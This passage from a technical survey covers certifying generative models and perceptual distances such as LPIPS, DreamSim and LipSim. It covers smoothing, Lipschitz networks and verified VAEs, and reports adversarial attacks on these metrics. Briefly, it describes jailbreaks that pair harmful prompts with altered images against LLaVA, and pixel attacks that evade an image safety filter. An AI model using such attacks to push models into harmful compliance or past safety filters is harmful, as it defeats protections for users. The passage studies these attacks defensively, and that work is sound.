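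Ghazanfari and colleagues call this bound loose too. Here the looseness comes from allowing for the worst generator with the same share of passing outputs, not from the triangle inequality. For the imaginary generator with one active direction, this looseness was small compared with the factor of ten.

### Letting another model judge the output

A second model can also answer the yes/no question. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) certify models that take an image and a text prompt and return text. The certificates cover changes to the image. Two answers rarely match word for word, so counting votes for exact answers would be useless. Another language model, the oracle, sorts the answers into classes instead. The classes can be harmful and harmless, the commands a robot accepts, or groups of answers with the same meaning. If there are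 two classes and one receives a share p of the answers greater than one half, it keeps its majority for every change up to σΦ⁻¹(p). For an image generator, the oracle could be a detector that checks whether the picture contains a person.

An oracle makes mistakes. Suppose that it confuses the two classes at the same rate e in both directions and puts a share q of the answers into the majority class. The true share is then

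p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.94. The mistakes make the majority look smaller than it is, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can safely use q in place of p without knowing e, as long as e is below one half.

This conclusion depends on equal error rates in both directions. If an oracle misses 10% of the harmful answers but never flags a harmless one, an observed harmless share of 90% means a true share of only 88.9%, and q is too optimistic. A perceptual distance with a fixed tolerance doesn't have this problem, because the guarantee is about the distance itself.

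Seferis and colleagues also studied how many samples a certificate needs, and argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer than usual are enough with minimal loss. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, using a published collection of harmful prompts that an attacker combines with an altered image to make the model comply. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about half of the radius with 10,000. That loss is considerable, but certification was also much faster, taking 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000 on four A100 graphics cards.

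We can roughly reproduce the loss with a short calculation. Even if all n outputs pass, we can only conclude that the true share is at least α^(1/n), where α is the allowed failure probability. For α = 0.001, the value in their test, this gives:

| Samples | Largest provable share | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |

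The first radius is 61% of the second and 47% of the third, close to the measured ratios. A hundred samples are therefore a sensible choice if the radius only needs to be about σ and nearly all outputs pass.

Center smoothing as published can't make the same saving. At ε1 = σ with Δ = 0.08, its correction for 100 measured distances is 0.16, which raises the required quantile above 1. An exact binomial calculation would help here too, by letting us use the 97th smallest of the 100 distances as R̂. Finding and checking the center would still take thousands of samples.

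### Averaging the features

The average of many sharp pictures is blurred, but a program that works only with features doesn't need a picture. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, smooth an encoder, a network φ that turns an image x into a feature vector φ(x) of length 1. They add Gaussian noise to the pixels and return the average of the resulting feature vectors, φ̄(x). The guarantee depends on the score

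S = ½ (1 + E[cos(φ(x + noise), φ(x))]),

where E is the average over the noise. S lies between 0 and 1, and S = 0.95 means that the features of the noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.90 with those of the clean image. For every x′ within ε of x,

cos(φ̄(x′), φ(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that the right-hand side is positive.

The proof fixes φ(x) and gives every image u the score ½(1 + cos(φ(u), φ(x))). The Gaussian bound for yes/no answers also holds for any score between 0 and 1, because each score can be treated as the probability that a weighted coin comes up "yes". The expected share of yes answers is then the average score. Around x this average is S, so around x′ it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ).

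Doubling this value and subtracting 1 gives a lower bound on the average cosine between φ(x) and the features of the noisy copies of x′. Since all these vectors have length 1, the average cosine equals the inner product of φ̄(x′) and φ(x). The cosine between φ̄(x′) and φ(x) is this inner product divided by the length of φ̄(x′). An average of vectors of length 1 is never longer than 1, so the division cannot lower a positive value.

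With S = 0.95 and ε = σ/2, the bound is 2Φ(1.645 − 0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.75. At ε = σ it falls to 0.48.

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet photographs and counted an image as protected if the bound was above 0.5. They left the encoders unchanged but added a booster, with one small network to remove noise before the encoder and another to correct the features after it. The table gives their results for σ = 0.5.

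| Encoder | Average radius without booster | Average radius with booster | Protected at ε = 0.25, with booster | Protected at ε = 0.5, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

Most of the protection therefore comes from the booster. For CLIP, a radius of 0.455 corresponds to S ≈ 0.94, so the example above is close to typical.

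Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected encoders directly, which gives some idea of how conservative the certificates are. Under the stronger of two attacks, the CLIP features of 58% of the images still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 after changes of length 4, about nine times the average certified radius. A better attack might narrow this gap.

Xia and colleagues estimated S from 10,000 noisy copies per image. They describe a confidence margin for the sampling error in ordinary randomized smoothing, which they used as a comparison, but not for the error in S. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with a failure probability of 0.001 would lower S from 0.95 to 0.93 and the bound in the example from 0.75 to 0.68. The published radii are therefore probably somewhat too large for a certificate with a stated confidence.

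A bound on features can also certify a classifier's decision. Xia and colleagues added a simple classifier that picks the class whose prototype vector has the largest cosine with the image's features. With CLIP, the average certified radius for the label was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ordinary randomized smoothing. The radius for the label is larger than the radius for the features because the features can move quite far before another class wins. Results were much weaker for matching photographs with captions, since many captions are nearly as close as the right one. With CLIP and σ = 0.25, the certified share of correct first choices fell from 45.2% for unchanged images to 10.8% at ε = 0.25.

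In complete vision-language models, smoothing the encoder helped against changes far larger than the certified ones. Under one strong attack, it raised LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on a classification task from 3.8% to 87.2%. This is good empirical evidence, but no certificate covers it. The smoothing also averaged only eight noisy copies, whereas the theorem is about the exact average.

### From an encoder to a generator

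The proof works for any function that returns vectors of length 1, so we can apply it to a generator followed by an encoder, adding the noise to the latent vector. If S = 0.95, then for every x′ within σ/2 of x, the average feature vector of the pictures generated from noisy copies of x′ has a cosine of at least 0.75 with the features of the base model's picture for x.

This certifies a feature vector with no corresponding image, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who wants to look at the result. It could be useful for a search engine or a filter that only compares features.

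An intermediate step of the proof does apply to real pictures. Before combining the features into one vector, we bound the average cosine between the base model's picture for x and the random pictures around x′. With DreamSim's features, the average DreamSim distance from the base model's picture for x is therefore 0.10 for the random pictures around x and at most 0.25 for those around x′. Like the answer to a yes/no question, this bound applies to random outputs without a factor of ten, but it limits their average distance rather than the share of them within a tolerance.

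If a program uses only smoothed features, the relevant comparison is between φ̄(x) and φ̄(x′). We can limit the distance between them with the bound on averages that served as the baseline in the tests of center smoothing. For vectors of length 1, the average can move by at most 2(2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1), which is 0.39 at ε = σ/2. With S = 0.95, φ̄(x) has length at least 0.90, so a movement of 0.39 can turn it by at most 26 degrees. The cosine between the two smoothed vectors is therefore at least 0.90. This guarantee is stronger than the theorem's 0.75, which is for a smoothed vector and an unsmoothed one.

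### Smoothing a quality score

Image-quality models return a single number. Because numbers can be ordered, median smoothing can run such a model on many noisy copies of an image and return the median score. Whether a score is at most y is a yes/no question, so the Gaussian bound applies for every threshold y. The median for any x′ within ε of x therefore lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the scores of noisy copies of x. For ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

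In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) applied median smoothing to models that rate the quality of a single picture. Pixel noise is a particular problem for this task because it is itself a quality defect and can hide fainter ones. The researchers therefore trained a small network to remove the noise before the model rates the picture. They trained it partly by penalising rankings that differed from people's.

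Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, avoid noisy pictures by adding the noise to the features. The method works as follows:

1. Run the quality model's feature network once on the image, or on the image and a reference if the model compares two.
2. Reduce the features to 512 numbers between 0 and 1 with a small trained network.
3. Make 2,000 copies of these numbers and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_f to each.
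4. Compute a quality score for each copy with a second small network, the scorer, and return the median.
5. Read off the 16th and 84th percentiles, with a margin for sampling error, as limits on the score for any change in the features of length up to σ_f.
6. Convert σ_f into a permitted change of the image.

The tests included LPIPS, DreamSim and DISTS, another distance based on deep features. Both small networks learn from human quality ratings, so the certified number is a new quality score computed from these models' features, and not the LPIPS or DreamSim distance itself. Shumitskaya and colleagues measured the rank correlation with human ratings on KADID-10k, a collection of distorted photographs, and averaged it over the three models:

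| Noise level | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing with noise on the pixels | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| The same with the noise-removing network from *Stochastic BIQA* | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| FS-IQA, with noise on the features | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Without a certificate, FS-IQA also takes only 40 milliseconds per image, while the pixel methods take 6 to 10 seconds because they run the whole model on every noisy copy. With a certificate, FS-IQA takes 7.5 seconds.

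The accuracy figures favour FS-IQA for two reasons unrelated to where the noise is added. FS-IQA trains a new scorer on the same kind of photographs used in the test, and the noise levels are not comparable. A σ of 0.5 on pixels and a σ_f of 0.5 on features protect against image changes of very different sizes. A fair comparison would fix the permitted image change and then compare the accuracy and the width of the limits.

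### Why the input radius is an estimate

The last step of FS-IQA needs the Jacobian J, the matrix of the rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. Its largest singular value, ‖J‖, is the rate in the direction in which the features change fastest. If the features changed at constant rates, an image change of length ε would move them by at most ‖J‖ε. FS-IQA therefore sets the input radius to

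ε_x = σ_f / ‖J‖.

But the rates are measured only at the image itself, and they can be much higher a short distance away. For example, if an image has one pixel value x and one feature B(x) = x + 50x², the rate at x = 0 is 1, so the formula gives ε_x = 0.1 for σ_f = 0.1. But at x = 0.1 the feature has moved by 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, six times the permitted amount. The limits on the score may then fail, even though the median-smoothing theorem for the features is correct.

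FS-IQA abstains if ‖J‖ is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5% of the images. This rule excludes images around which the features seem to barely change, where the formula would give an implausibly large radius. It doesn't exclude the example, because the rate at x = 0 is ordinary.

We can turn the estimate into a guarantee by bounding the error of the linear approximation. Suppose the Jacobian changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the features move by at most ‖J‖ε + Lε²/2, and the safe radius is the largest ε that keeps this at or below σ_f. In the example, L is 100 and the safe radius is 0.036 instead of 0.1. Such a bound is hard to obtain for a deep network, and Shumitskaya and colleagues don't give one. Their theorem assumes the linear approximation, so its radius is an estimate.

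The same calculation could start from a generator's latent vector instead of pixels. It would give an informative estimate because it covers the direction that random tests usually miss. A guarantee would require a limit on the rate of change everywhere within the radius. One way to get this limit is to use a Lipschitz network, which has it built in.

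## Can the guarantee be had without sampling?

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for every two inputs,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂.

The Lipschitz constant L of a network f limits how much f can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If we know L, we know that changing the input by at most ε moves the output by at most Lε. This bound needs no noise, has no failure probability, and applies to f itself instead of a smoothed version.

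### Layers that never stretch distances

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1.

For an ordinary trained network, the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large. If one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together change nothing. Their true combined constant is 1, but the product is 100. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of about a million. The attention layers in all transformers have no finite constant, because they multiply parts of the input with each other, so the output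 can change faster and faster as the input grows.

We can avoid this by building a network only from layers with a constant of at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. A typical layer of this kind multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Penalizing non-orthogonal matrices during training makes them only approximately orthogonal, which is not enough for a proof. Stricter methods either compute the matrix with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, such as exp(θ − θᵀ) for any square matrix θ, or change the training algorithm so that every step keeps the matrix orthogonal.

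A 1-Lipschitz classifier needs only one run to produce both a label and a certificate. Moving the input by ε moves the list of scores by at most ε, so the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2 ε. If the best score is 0.7 above the second best, no input change smaller than 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.5 can change the label.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such classifiers to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its largest model was right on 57.0% of the test images and provably right on 41.2% for changes up to 36/255, or 0.14. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached 49% in 2019 for changes up to 0.5, so smoothing is still clearly ahead on large photographs.

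### LipSim

Ghazanfari and colleagues built their perceptual distance, LipSim, from a 1-Lipschitz network. DreamSim's own networks are transformers, so LipSim trains a new network to imitate them:

1. Build a student network from 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers, each of a type that can't stretch distances whatever its parameters are.
2. Train it on ImageNet photographs, without labels, to return the same feature vectors as DreamSim.
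3. Place the feature vectors on the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length 1.
4. Fine-tune the student on the human choices in NIGHTS. The training penalty vanishes only when the preferred image is closer by a margin of up to 0.5, compared with 0.05 for DreamSim.

The third step needs care because dividing vectors by their lengths can greatly increase the distances between them. For example, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart before the division and 1.41 apart afterwards. But the division never increases the distance between two vectors of length 1 or more. LipSim therefore adds a constant vector to the features to make them longer, abstains if any is still shorter than 1, and otherwise scales them down to length 1. It never had to abstain on NIGHTS.

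The distance d is again one minus the cosine. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that changing the pixels of an image x₁ by δ changes its distance from any other image x₂ by at most the length of δ:

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The change in the cosine is the inner product of the change in x₁'s features, which has length at most ‖δ‖₂, and the features of x₂, which have length 1. The magnitude of an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the cosine changes by at most ‖δ‖₂.

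A similar argument gives a certified radius for LipSim's judgment of which of two candidate images is closer to a reference. The radius is the difference between the candidates' distances to the reference, divided by the distance between their feature vectors. If the distances are 0.1 and 0.4 and the feature vectors are 0.8 apart, a change to the reference must have length at least 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.38 to reverse the judgment. The guarantee assumes that the candidate images stay unchanged.

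These are the 2023 results on NIGHTS, given as the percentage of answers that agree with people. The last three columns count only answers certified for changes up to the stated length.

| Training margin | Unchanged images | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

DreamSim agrees with people 96.2% of the time on the same images, so LipSim's certificates come with a drop of more than ten points in agreement. The certified lengths are also tiny. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range gives a length of 0.14.

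LipSim withstands actual attacks much better than its certificates guarantee, so the certificates are probably quite conservative. Under an attack of length 0.5, the version with margin 0.2 agreed with people 82.9% of the time, while DreamSim fell to 46.3%. At length 2, LipSim scored 72.2% and DreamSim 0.9%.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, question whether LipSim is useful in practice given its loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images instead. One of the resulting models agreed with people on 91.0% of the unchanged NIGHTS images and on 79.7% after attacks of length 3, compared with 61.8% for LipSim after the same attacks. It also did better than LipSim on the unchanged images, but it has no proven guarantee. Training a new LipSim on a larger 1-Lipschitz network such as LipNeXt may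 be a more promising way to get a certificate.

### What LipSim would give for a generator

LipSim certifies changes to pixels, and we want a certificate for changes to a latent vector. Ghazanfari and colleagues don't take this step, but we can derive it from their result. Suppose that a generator G, which maps latent vectors to pixel values, has a known constant L. Moving the latent vector by at most ε then moves the picture by at most Lε. LipSim's feature network f doesn't stretch this distance, so

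‖f(G(x)) − f(G(x′))‖₂ ≤ Lε.

As long as LipSim doesn't abstain, the cosine distance between the two pictures, which is half the square of this Euclidean distance, is therefore at most

(Lε)²/2.

With L = 10 and ε = 0.05, the largest input radius in the BigGAN experiment, the bound is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. It holds for all latent vectors at once and can be computed without running the generator. However, it loosens quickly as L grows. Cosine distances never exceed 2, so at ε = 0.05 the bound is useless once L reaches 40.

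If the images must be enlarged for the feature network, the enlargement counts as another layer. For instance, doubling the width and height by repeating every pixel doubles all Euclidean distances and quadruples the bound.

Large generators have no known Lipschitz constant L that is small enough. Multiplying the constants of their layers gives a number that is far too large. Many generators also contain attention layers, which have a finite constant only on a limited range of inputs, so we would also need to prove that the inputs stay in that range. Exact analysis is unrealistic because checking even one property of a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete.

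The true constant can't be very small either. Suppose the pixel values of two unrelated BigGAN pictures typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 49,152 values, the pictures are about 67 apart, while their latent vectors are about 16 apart, so L must be at least 4. L is probably several times higher, since a few directions account for most of the change in the image.

A guarantee without sampling would also require LipSim's distance, because the feature networks of LPIPS and DreamSim have no useful known Lipschitz constant. LPIPS also divides the features at each position by their length, which can magnify differences where that length is small.

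### Autoencoders with built-in guarantees

Small generators can be trained to have a known Lipschitz constant. Barrett and colleagues did this for VAEs, with an attacker who changes the encoder's input image. They used three networks of three fully connected layers each: one for the mean of the latent vector, one for the spread of the noise added to it, and the decoder. The user chooses the Lipschitz constants before training, and the method keeps the layers orthogonal and scales their outputs to match those constants.

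In the proof, the encoder limits how far the change can move the distribution of latent vectors, and the decoder limits how much this movement can grow. The experiments used small greyscale images of digits and clothes (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) and a tolerance of r = 8 in pixel distance, with a probability above one half. Constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Smaller constants made the reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the models about as easy to attack as ordinary models.

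If all constants in their formula are 5 and the standard deviations of the encoder's noise form a vector of length 0.1, the guarantee covers image changes up to a length of 0.22. With constants of 10, it covers changes only up to 0.05. The tolerance is generous, because a distance of 8 corresponds to turning 64 of the 784 pixels from black to white.

The decoder alone is more relevant here. If the latent vector moves by 0.05, the picture from a decoder with a Lipschitz constant of 5 is certain to change by at most 0.25 in pixel distance. The derivation above requires this kind of generator, although the decoder provides one only for very simple pictures.

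Other methods follow ranges of values through a network instead of using a single constant. Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. It is fast but ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Such errors accumulate over the layers, so the method works well only for networks trained to keep the ranges narrow. Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, trained a VAE this way, but their certificate bounds the likelihood the model assigns to an altered image, not a distance between images.

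*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to reconstruction errors with a method called CIVET. An attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. Interval arithmetic in the encoder bounds the possible means and spreads of the latent vector. CIVET then finds a box in latent space that contains the latent vector with a probability of at least 95%, whichever permitted change the attacker makes. Passing this box through the decoder gives an upper limit on the mean squared error between the output and the original picture, and training lowers this limit.

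Xu and colleagues used encoders and decoders with three convolutional layers and one linear layer. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training | Error on unchanged images | Certified error | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 45 |
| Lipschitz VAE | 0.0112 | 0.0267 | 73 |
| CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 296 |

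A mean squared error of 0.0153 corresponds to a typical error of 12% of the brightness range, compared with 46% for the certified error after ordinary training. CIVET did better than the Lipschitz VAE in nearly all tests. One exception was MNIST with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, where the Lipschitz VAE had a slightly lower certified error (0.0486 vs. 0.0507).

CIVET's treatment of the decoder would also work for an attacker who changes the latent vector directly, but a box fits a Euclidean ball poorly. In 64 dimensions, the smallest box around a ball of radius ε has corners 8ε from the center, and the bound has to cover them too.

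### Following a line through latent space

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) analyses decoders without retraining them, but only along a straight line between two latent vectors. A network of linear layers and ReLUs turns a line segment into a chain of segments, with a new corner wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Following every segment would give an exact answer, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with depth. The paper's method, APPROXLINE, replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes, propagates the boxes using interval arithmetic and follows the remaining segments exactly.

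The largest decoder had 74,128 neurons and produced faces of 64 by 64 pixels. A second network detected 40 attributes in these faces, such as baldness. For 100 pairs of faces with matching attributes, APPROXLINE computed lower and upper bounds on the share of the line where the detector's output stays the same. The bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart and took under 30 seconds to compute. Exact analysis often ran out of memory, and sampling often hit the 60-second time limit before it reached the same precision.

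In one example, the line ran from a face to the same face with a mustache. Mirman and colleagues proved that 30 of the 40 attributes stay the same along the entire line. The verdict on "no beard" is the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

APPROXLINE could in principle bound a distance as well. The pixel distance from a fixed image is largest at one end of each segment, so we only have to check the chain's corners and the boxes' corners. This would be a good way to certify a known editing direction, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker who can choose the direction, because a ball contains infinitely many lines.

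### Comparison with center smoothing

The table compares the methods by kind of guarantee, whether they require retraining, the largest model tested and the output measure. The last row shows the derivation above.

| Method | Guarantee | Retraining | Largest test | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center smoothing | Probabilistic, from samples | No | BigGAN, 128 × 128, colour | LPIPS |
| Lipschitz VAE | Proven limit on a probability | Yes | Small convolutional VAE, 32 × 32, colour | Pixel distance |
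| CIVET | Proven limit on a probability | Yes | Small convolutional VAE, 32 × 32, colour | Pixel error |
| APPROXLINE | Deterministic, along a line | No | 74,128 neurons, 64 × 64, colour | Attribute detector |
| Lipschitz generator with LipSim | Deterministic | Yes, both networks | None | Perceptual distance |

The two VAE methods involve a probability only because a VAE draws random numbers while it runs. They compute a bound on this probability instead of estimating it from samples, so there is no sampling error.

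Center smoothing is the only method in the table that has certified a perceptual distance for an existing generator of photographs, but it needs about 14,000 generator runs per latent vector.

A Lipschitz bound can be much tighter than the one from center smoothing if the constant is accurate. For the imaginary generator with one active direction, the exact constant of the generator and feature network together would give an LPIPS bound of 1, equal to the largest actual change, while center smoothing gives 27. With 128 equal directions, the bounds are 1 and about 2,600. But the Lipschitz bound grows with the square of the constant, so overestimating the constant by a factor of just over 5 removes the advantage in the first case, and a factor of about 50 removes it in the second. In a network of 20 layers, an overestimate of 9% per layer is enough to remove the advantage in the first case.

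## Does a small certified distance mean that the images look alike?

The certificates for BigGAN bound the LPIPS distance between images, but a user wants to know whether the images look alike. LPIPS can be wrong about this in two ways. The distance can be small for two images that look different, which we call a missed difference, or large for two that look the same, which we call a false alarm.

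If the perceptual distance missed visible differences, the certificate would be meaningless, because two images within the certified output radius could look nothing alike. If it registers differences that people can't see, the measured radius R̂ and the bound can only increase, so the certificate becomes more pessimistic but stays valid.

### Producing both errors on purpose

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, attacked LPIPS in both ways, using 30 photographs. They produced missed differences as follows:

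1. Add slight noise to a photograph and compute the LPIPS distance between the noisy copy and the original.
2. Choose a very different photograph as the target.
3. Adjust the pixels of an image to bring it as close as possible to the target in pixel distance, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than the noisy copy's.

With the VGG version of LPIPS, the resulting images were on average 16 times as far from the original in pixel distance as the slightly noisy copy was. They looked very different from the original, although their LPIPS distance from it was no larger than the noisy copy's.

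To produce false alarms, Kettunen and colleagues kept the pixel distance small and adjusted the image to make LPIPS as large as possible. The altered images still looked much like the originals, but the LPIPS distance between each pair was on average 3.1 times the mean distance between different photographs in the set.

### Directions in which LPIPS barely changes

Kettunen and colleagues also examined how LPIPS grows around a single image. For a small pixel change v, the distance is approximately

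d(I, I + v) ≈ ½ vᵀHv,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. There is no linear term because the distance has its minimum, zero, at v = 0. The eigenvalues of H give the rate of growth in different directions.

On images of 64 by 64 pixels, the largest eigenvalue was on average about 112 million times the smallest. LPIPS grows with the square of the step, so a step in the flattest direction can be √112,000,000 ≈ 10,600 times as long as one in the steepest direction for the same LPIPS value. Random noise mixes all directions, so its effect depends on the average eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue was about 5.5 millionths of the average, so a step in the flattest direction could be about 425 times as long as random noise with the same LPIPS value. The quadratic formula fails well before a step gets that long, but it explains why the attack could go so far and why tests with random noise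 don't reveal the problem. Random changes to a latent vector likewise rarely find the direction in which the image changes fastest.

Max pooling is part of the cause. It passes on only the largest of several neighbouring features, so the others can change without affecting later layers.

Some of the weak directions are changes in colour. *Chroma Clues* (2026) compared noise of equal strength in the brightness and colour channels of an image and found that the brightness noise affected LPIPS about four times as strongly. People are also less sensitive to fine colour detail, so this is not entirely a fault. *CHROMA* (2026) used noise too weak to see and also found that LPIPS values for noise of equal strength differed greatly depending on the colour coordinates in which it was added.

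Newer distances also have weak directions. The distance in *JLD* (2026) counts only feature changes that affect the network's output. In a test on eight images, all changes had a pixel error of about 1% of the brightness range. Changes optimised to increase the new distance raised it to 134 times its value for random noise, but raised LPIPS to only 1.23 times its own value for random noise. Changes optimised to leave the new distance almost unaffected raised LPIPS to 14.5 times that value. The changes were too small to determine which distance is closer to human vision, but the results show that a bound on one distance may give little information about another.

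### Later attacks

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, produced false alarms on BAPPS, the data set behind LPIPS. They took the 12,227 comparisons where all five people agreed and altered the preferred version until the distance ranked it as less similar. Changing each pixel value by at most 1.5% of the brightness range reversed 78% of the correct rankings by the AlexNet version of LPIPS and 88% of those by the VGG version. Changing a single pixel reversed 82% and 66%, respectively.

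*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) altered photographs by up to 0.05 per pixel value to maximise the change in the features. Nearly all of the altered photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from their originals.

Croce and colleagues found that newer feature networks can miss visible differences between images. They started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels to bring its CLIP features as close as possible to those of a photograph. The result looked like noise. They also tested a filter that labels an image as safe or unsafe by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. With DreamSim as the distance, the filter recognised 95.6% of unsafe images, but only 5.4% after each pixel value was changed by up to 8/255, because most of the altered images were then closest to a safe image.

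### Pictures that come from a generator

In all these attacks, the optimiser could set every pixel separately, but a certificate for BigGAN compares two pictures that BigGAN produced. Each picture has 49,152 numbers, and for a given class the 128 entries of the latent vector determine all of them. An attacker can therefore use a pixel pattern that exploits a weak direction of LPIPS only if BigGAN can generate it.

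Smoothing gives the attacker even less control. The attacker can move the latent vector by at most ε1, but the returned picture comes from a randomly noised copy of that vector, and the noise is much larger than the move. To succeed reliably, the attacker would have to find a whole neighbourhood of latent vectors whose pictures look different from the original but have a small LPIPS distance from it.

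Optimised false alarms hardly affect R̂ either, because it is a high quantile of the distances to random pictures, and a few false alarms among them barely change it. False alarms would loosen the bound much only if they were common among BigGAN's ordinary pictures.

These are good reasons to expect that few large differences will be missed, but they are not part of the proof. Kumar and Goldstein's theorem limits d and does not cover how people see the pictures.

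Milder errors also occur without any attack. On the generated images in NIGHTS, LPIPS disagreed with the unanimous human choice in about 24% to 29% of cases, depending on the test, assigning the smaller distance to the image that looked more different. The BigGAN certificates cover much smaller changes than the differences between images in NIGHTS, so such errors may be less common within the certified range.

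A small certified distance is weaker evidence that images look alike when the generator was trained with LPIPS than when it learned from a discriminator instead, as BigGAN did. *Chroma Clues* explains that Stable Diffusion uses this kind of distance to control image quality when it converts latents to pixels. Training then penalises brightness errors much more than colour errors, so colour errors are more likely to remain. Such a generator may therefore produce the differences that barely change LPIPS.

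### What distance can people see?

*R-LPIPS* gives 0.5 as the value above which people can see the difference between two images. A certified output radius of 0.5 requires an R̂ of at most 0.05, or 0.056 with the factor of nine instead of ten. But the 0.5 threshold is doubtful and comes from a different scale.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports an experiment in which people saw a photograph and an altered version for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Two attacks, PPGD and LPA, altered the photographs within a fixed LPIPS limit. The table shows how often people answered "different". They gave that answer for 4.1% of identical pairs.

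| LPIPS limit | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |

Most people did not notice the change at a limit of 0.5, or even at 1. The two attacks gave quite different results at the same limit, so no single threshold fits both.

These values are for the square-root form of LPIPS, computed with AlexNet and without the fitted channel weights. The features are never negative, so the squared distance between two normalised feature vectors is at most 2. Over five layers the total is at most 10, so the largest possible distance is about 3.2. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, but this is still not a value of the weighted LPIPS that Kumar and Goldstein used, because the weights change each channel's contribution.

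*RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of generated pictures, offers another comparison:

| Largest change per pixel value | Average LPIPS | R̂ needed to certify this value (factor of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

*RAID* describes the two larger changes as clearly measurable and structural, and does not call even the smallest one imperceptible. A bound of 0.5 therefore seems too loose to guarantee that the images look the same. LPIPS values also depend on the feature network and the size of the images. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) shrinks its images to 64 by 64 pixels before computing LPIPS, and notes that its bound applies only at that resolution.

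It would be best to measure the detection threshold for the generator in question. *MAME* (2025) shows a way to do this. Images changed along several dimensions until each participant could just detect the difference, and the researchers then computed LPIPS for the images at that threshold. A similar experiment with pairs of BigGAN images would show how small ε2 has to be. Since equal LPIPS distances can differ in visibility, a cautious user would choose a value at which people rarely notice any kind of change.

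### Averaging LPIPS over random transformations

Center smoothing works with many distances, so we can replace LPIPS with one that is harder to fool. Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS for this purpose. It applies the same random transformation T to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages the result over all possible transformations:

d_E(a, b) = E[d(T(a), T(b))].

E-LPIPS shifts, flips and shrinks the images, changes their brightness and swaps their colour channels. It also compares all of VGG's convolutional layers and the input colours, replaces max pooling with average pooling, and randomly switches off 1% of the features.

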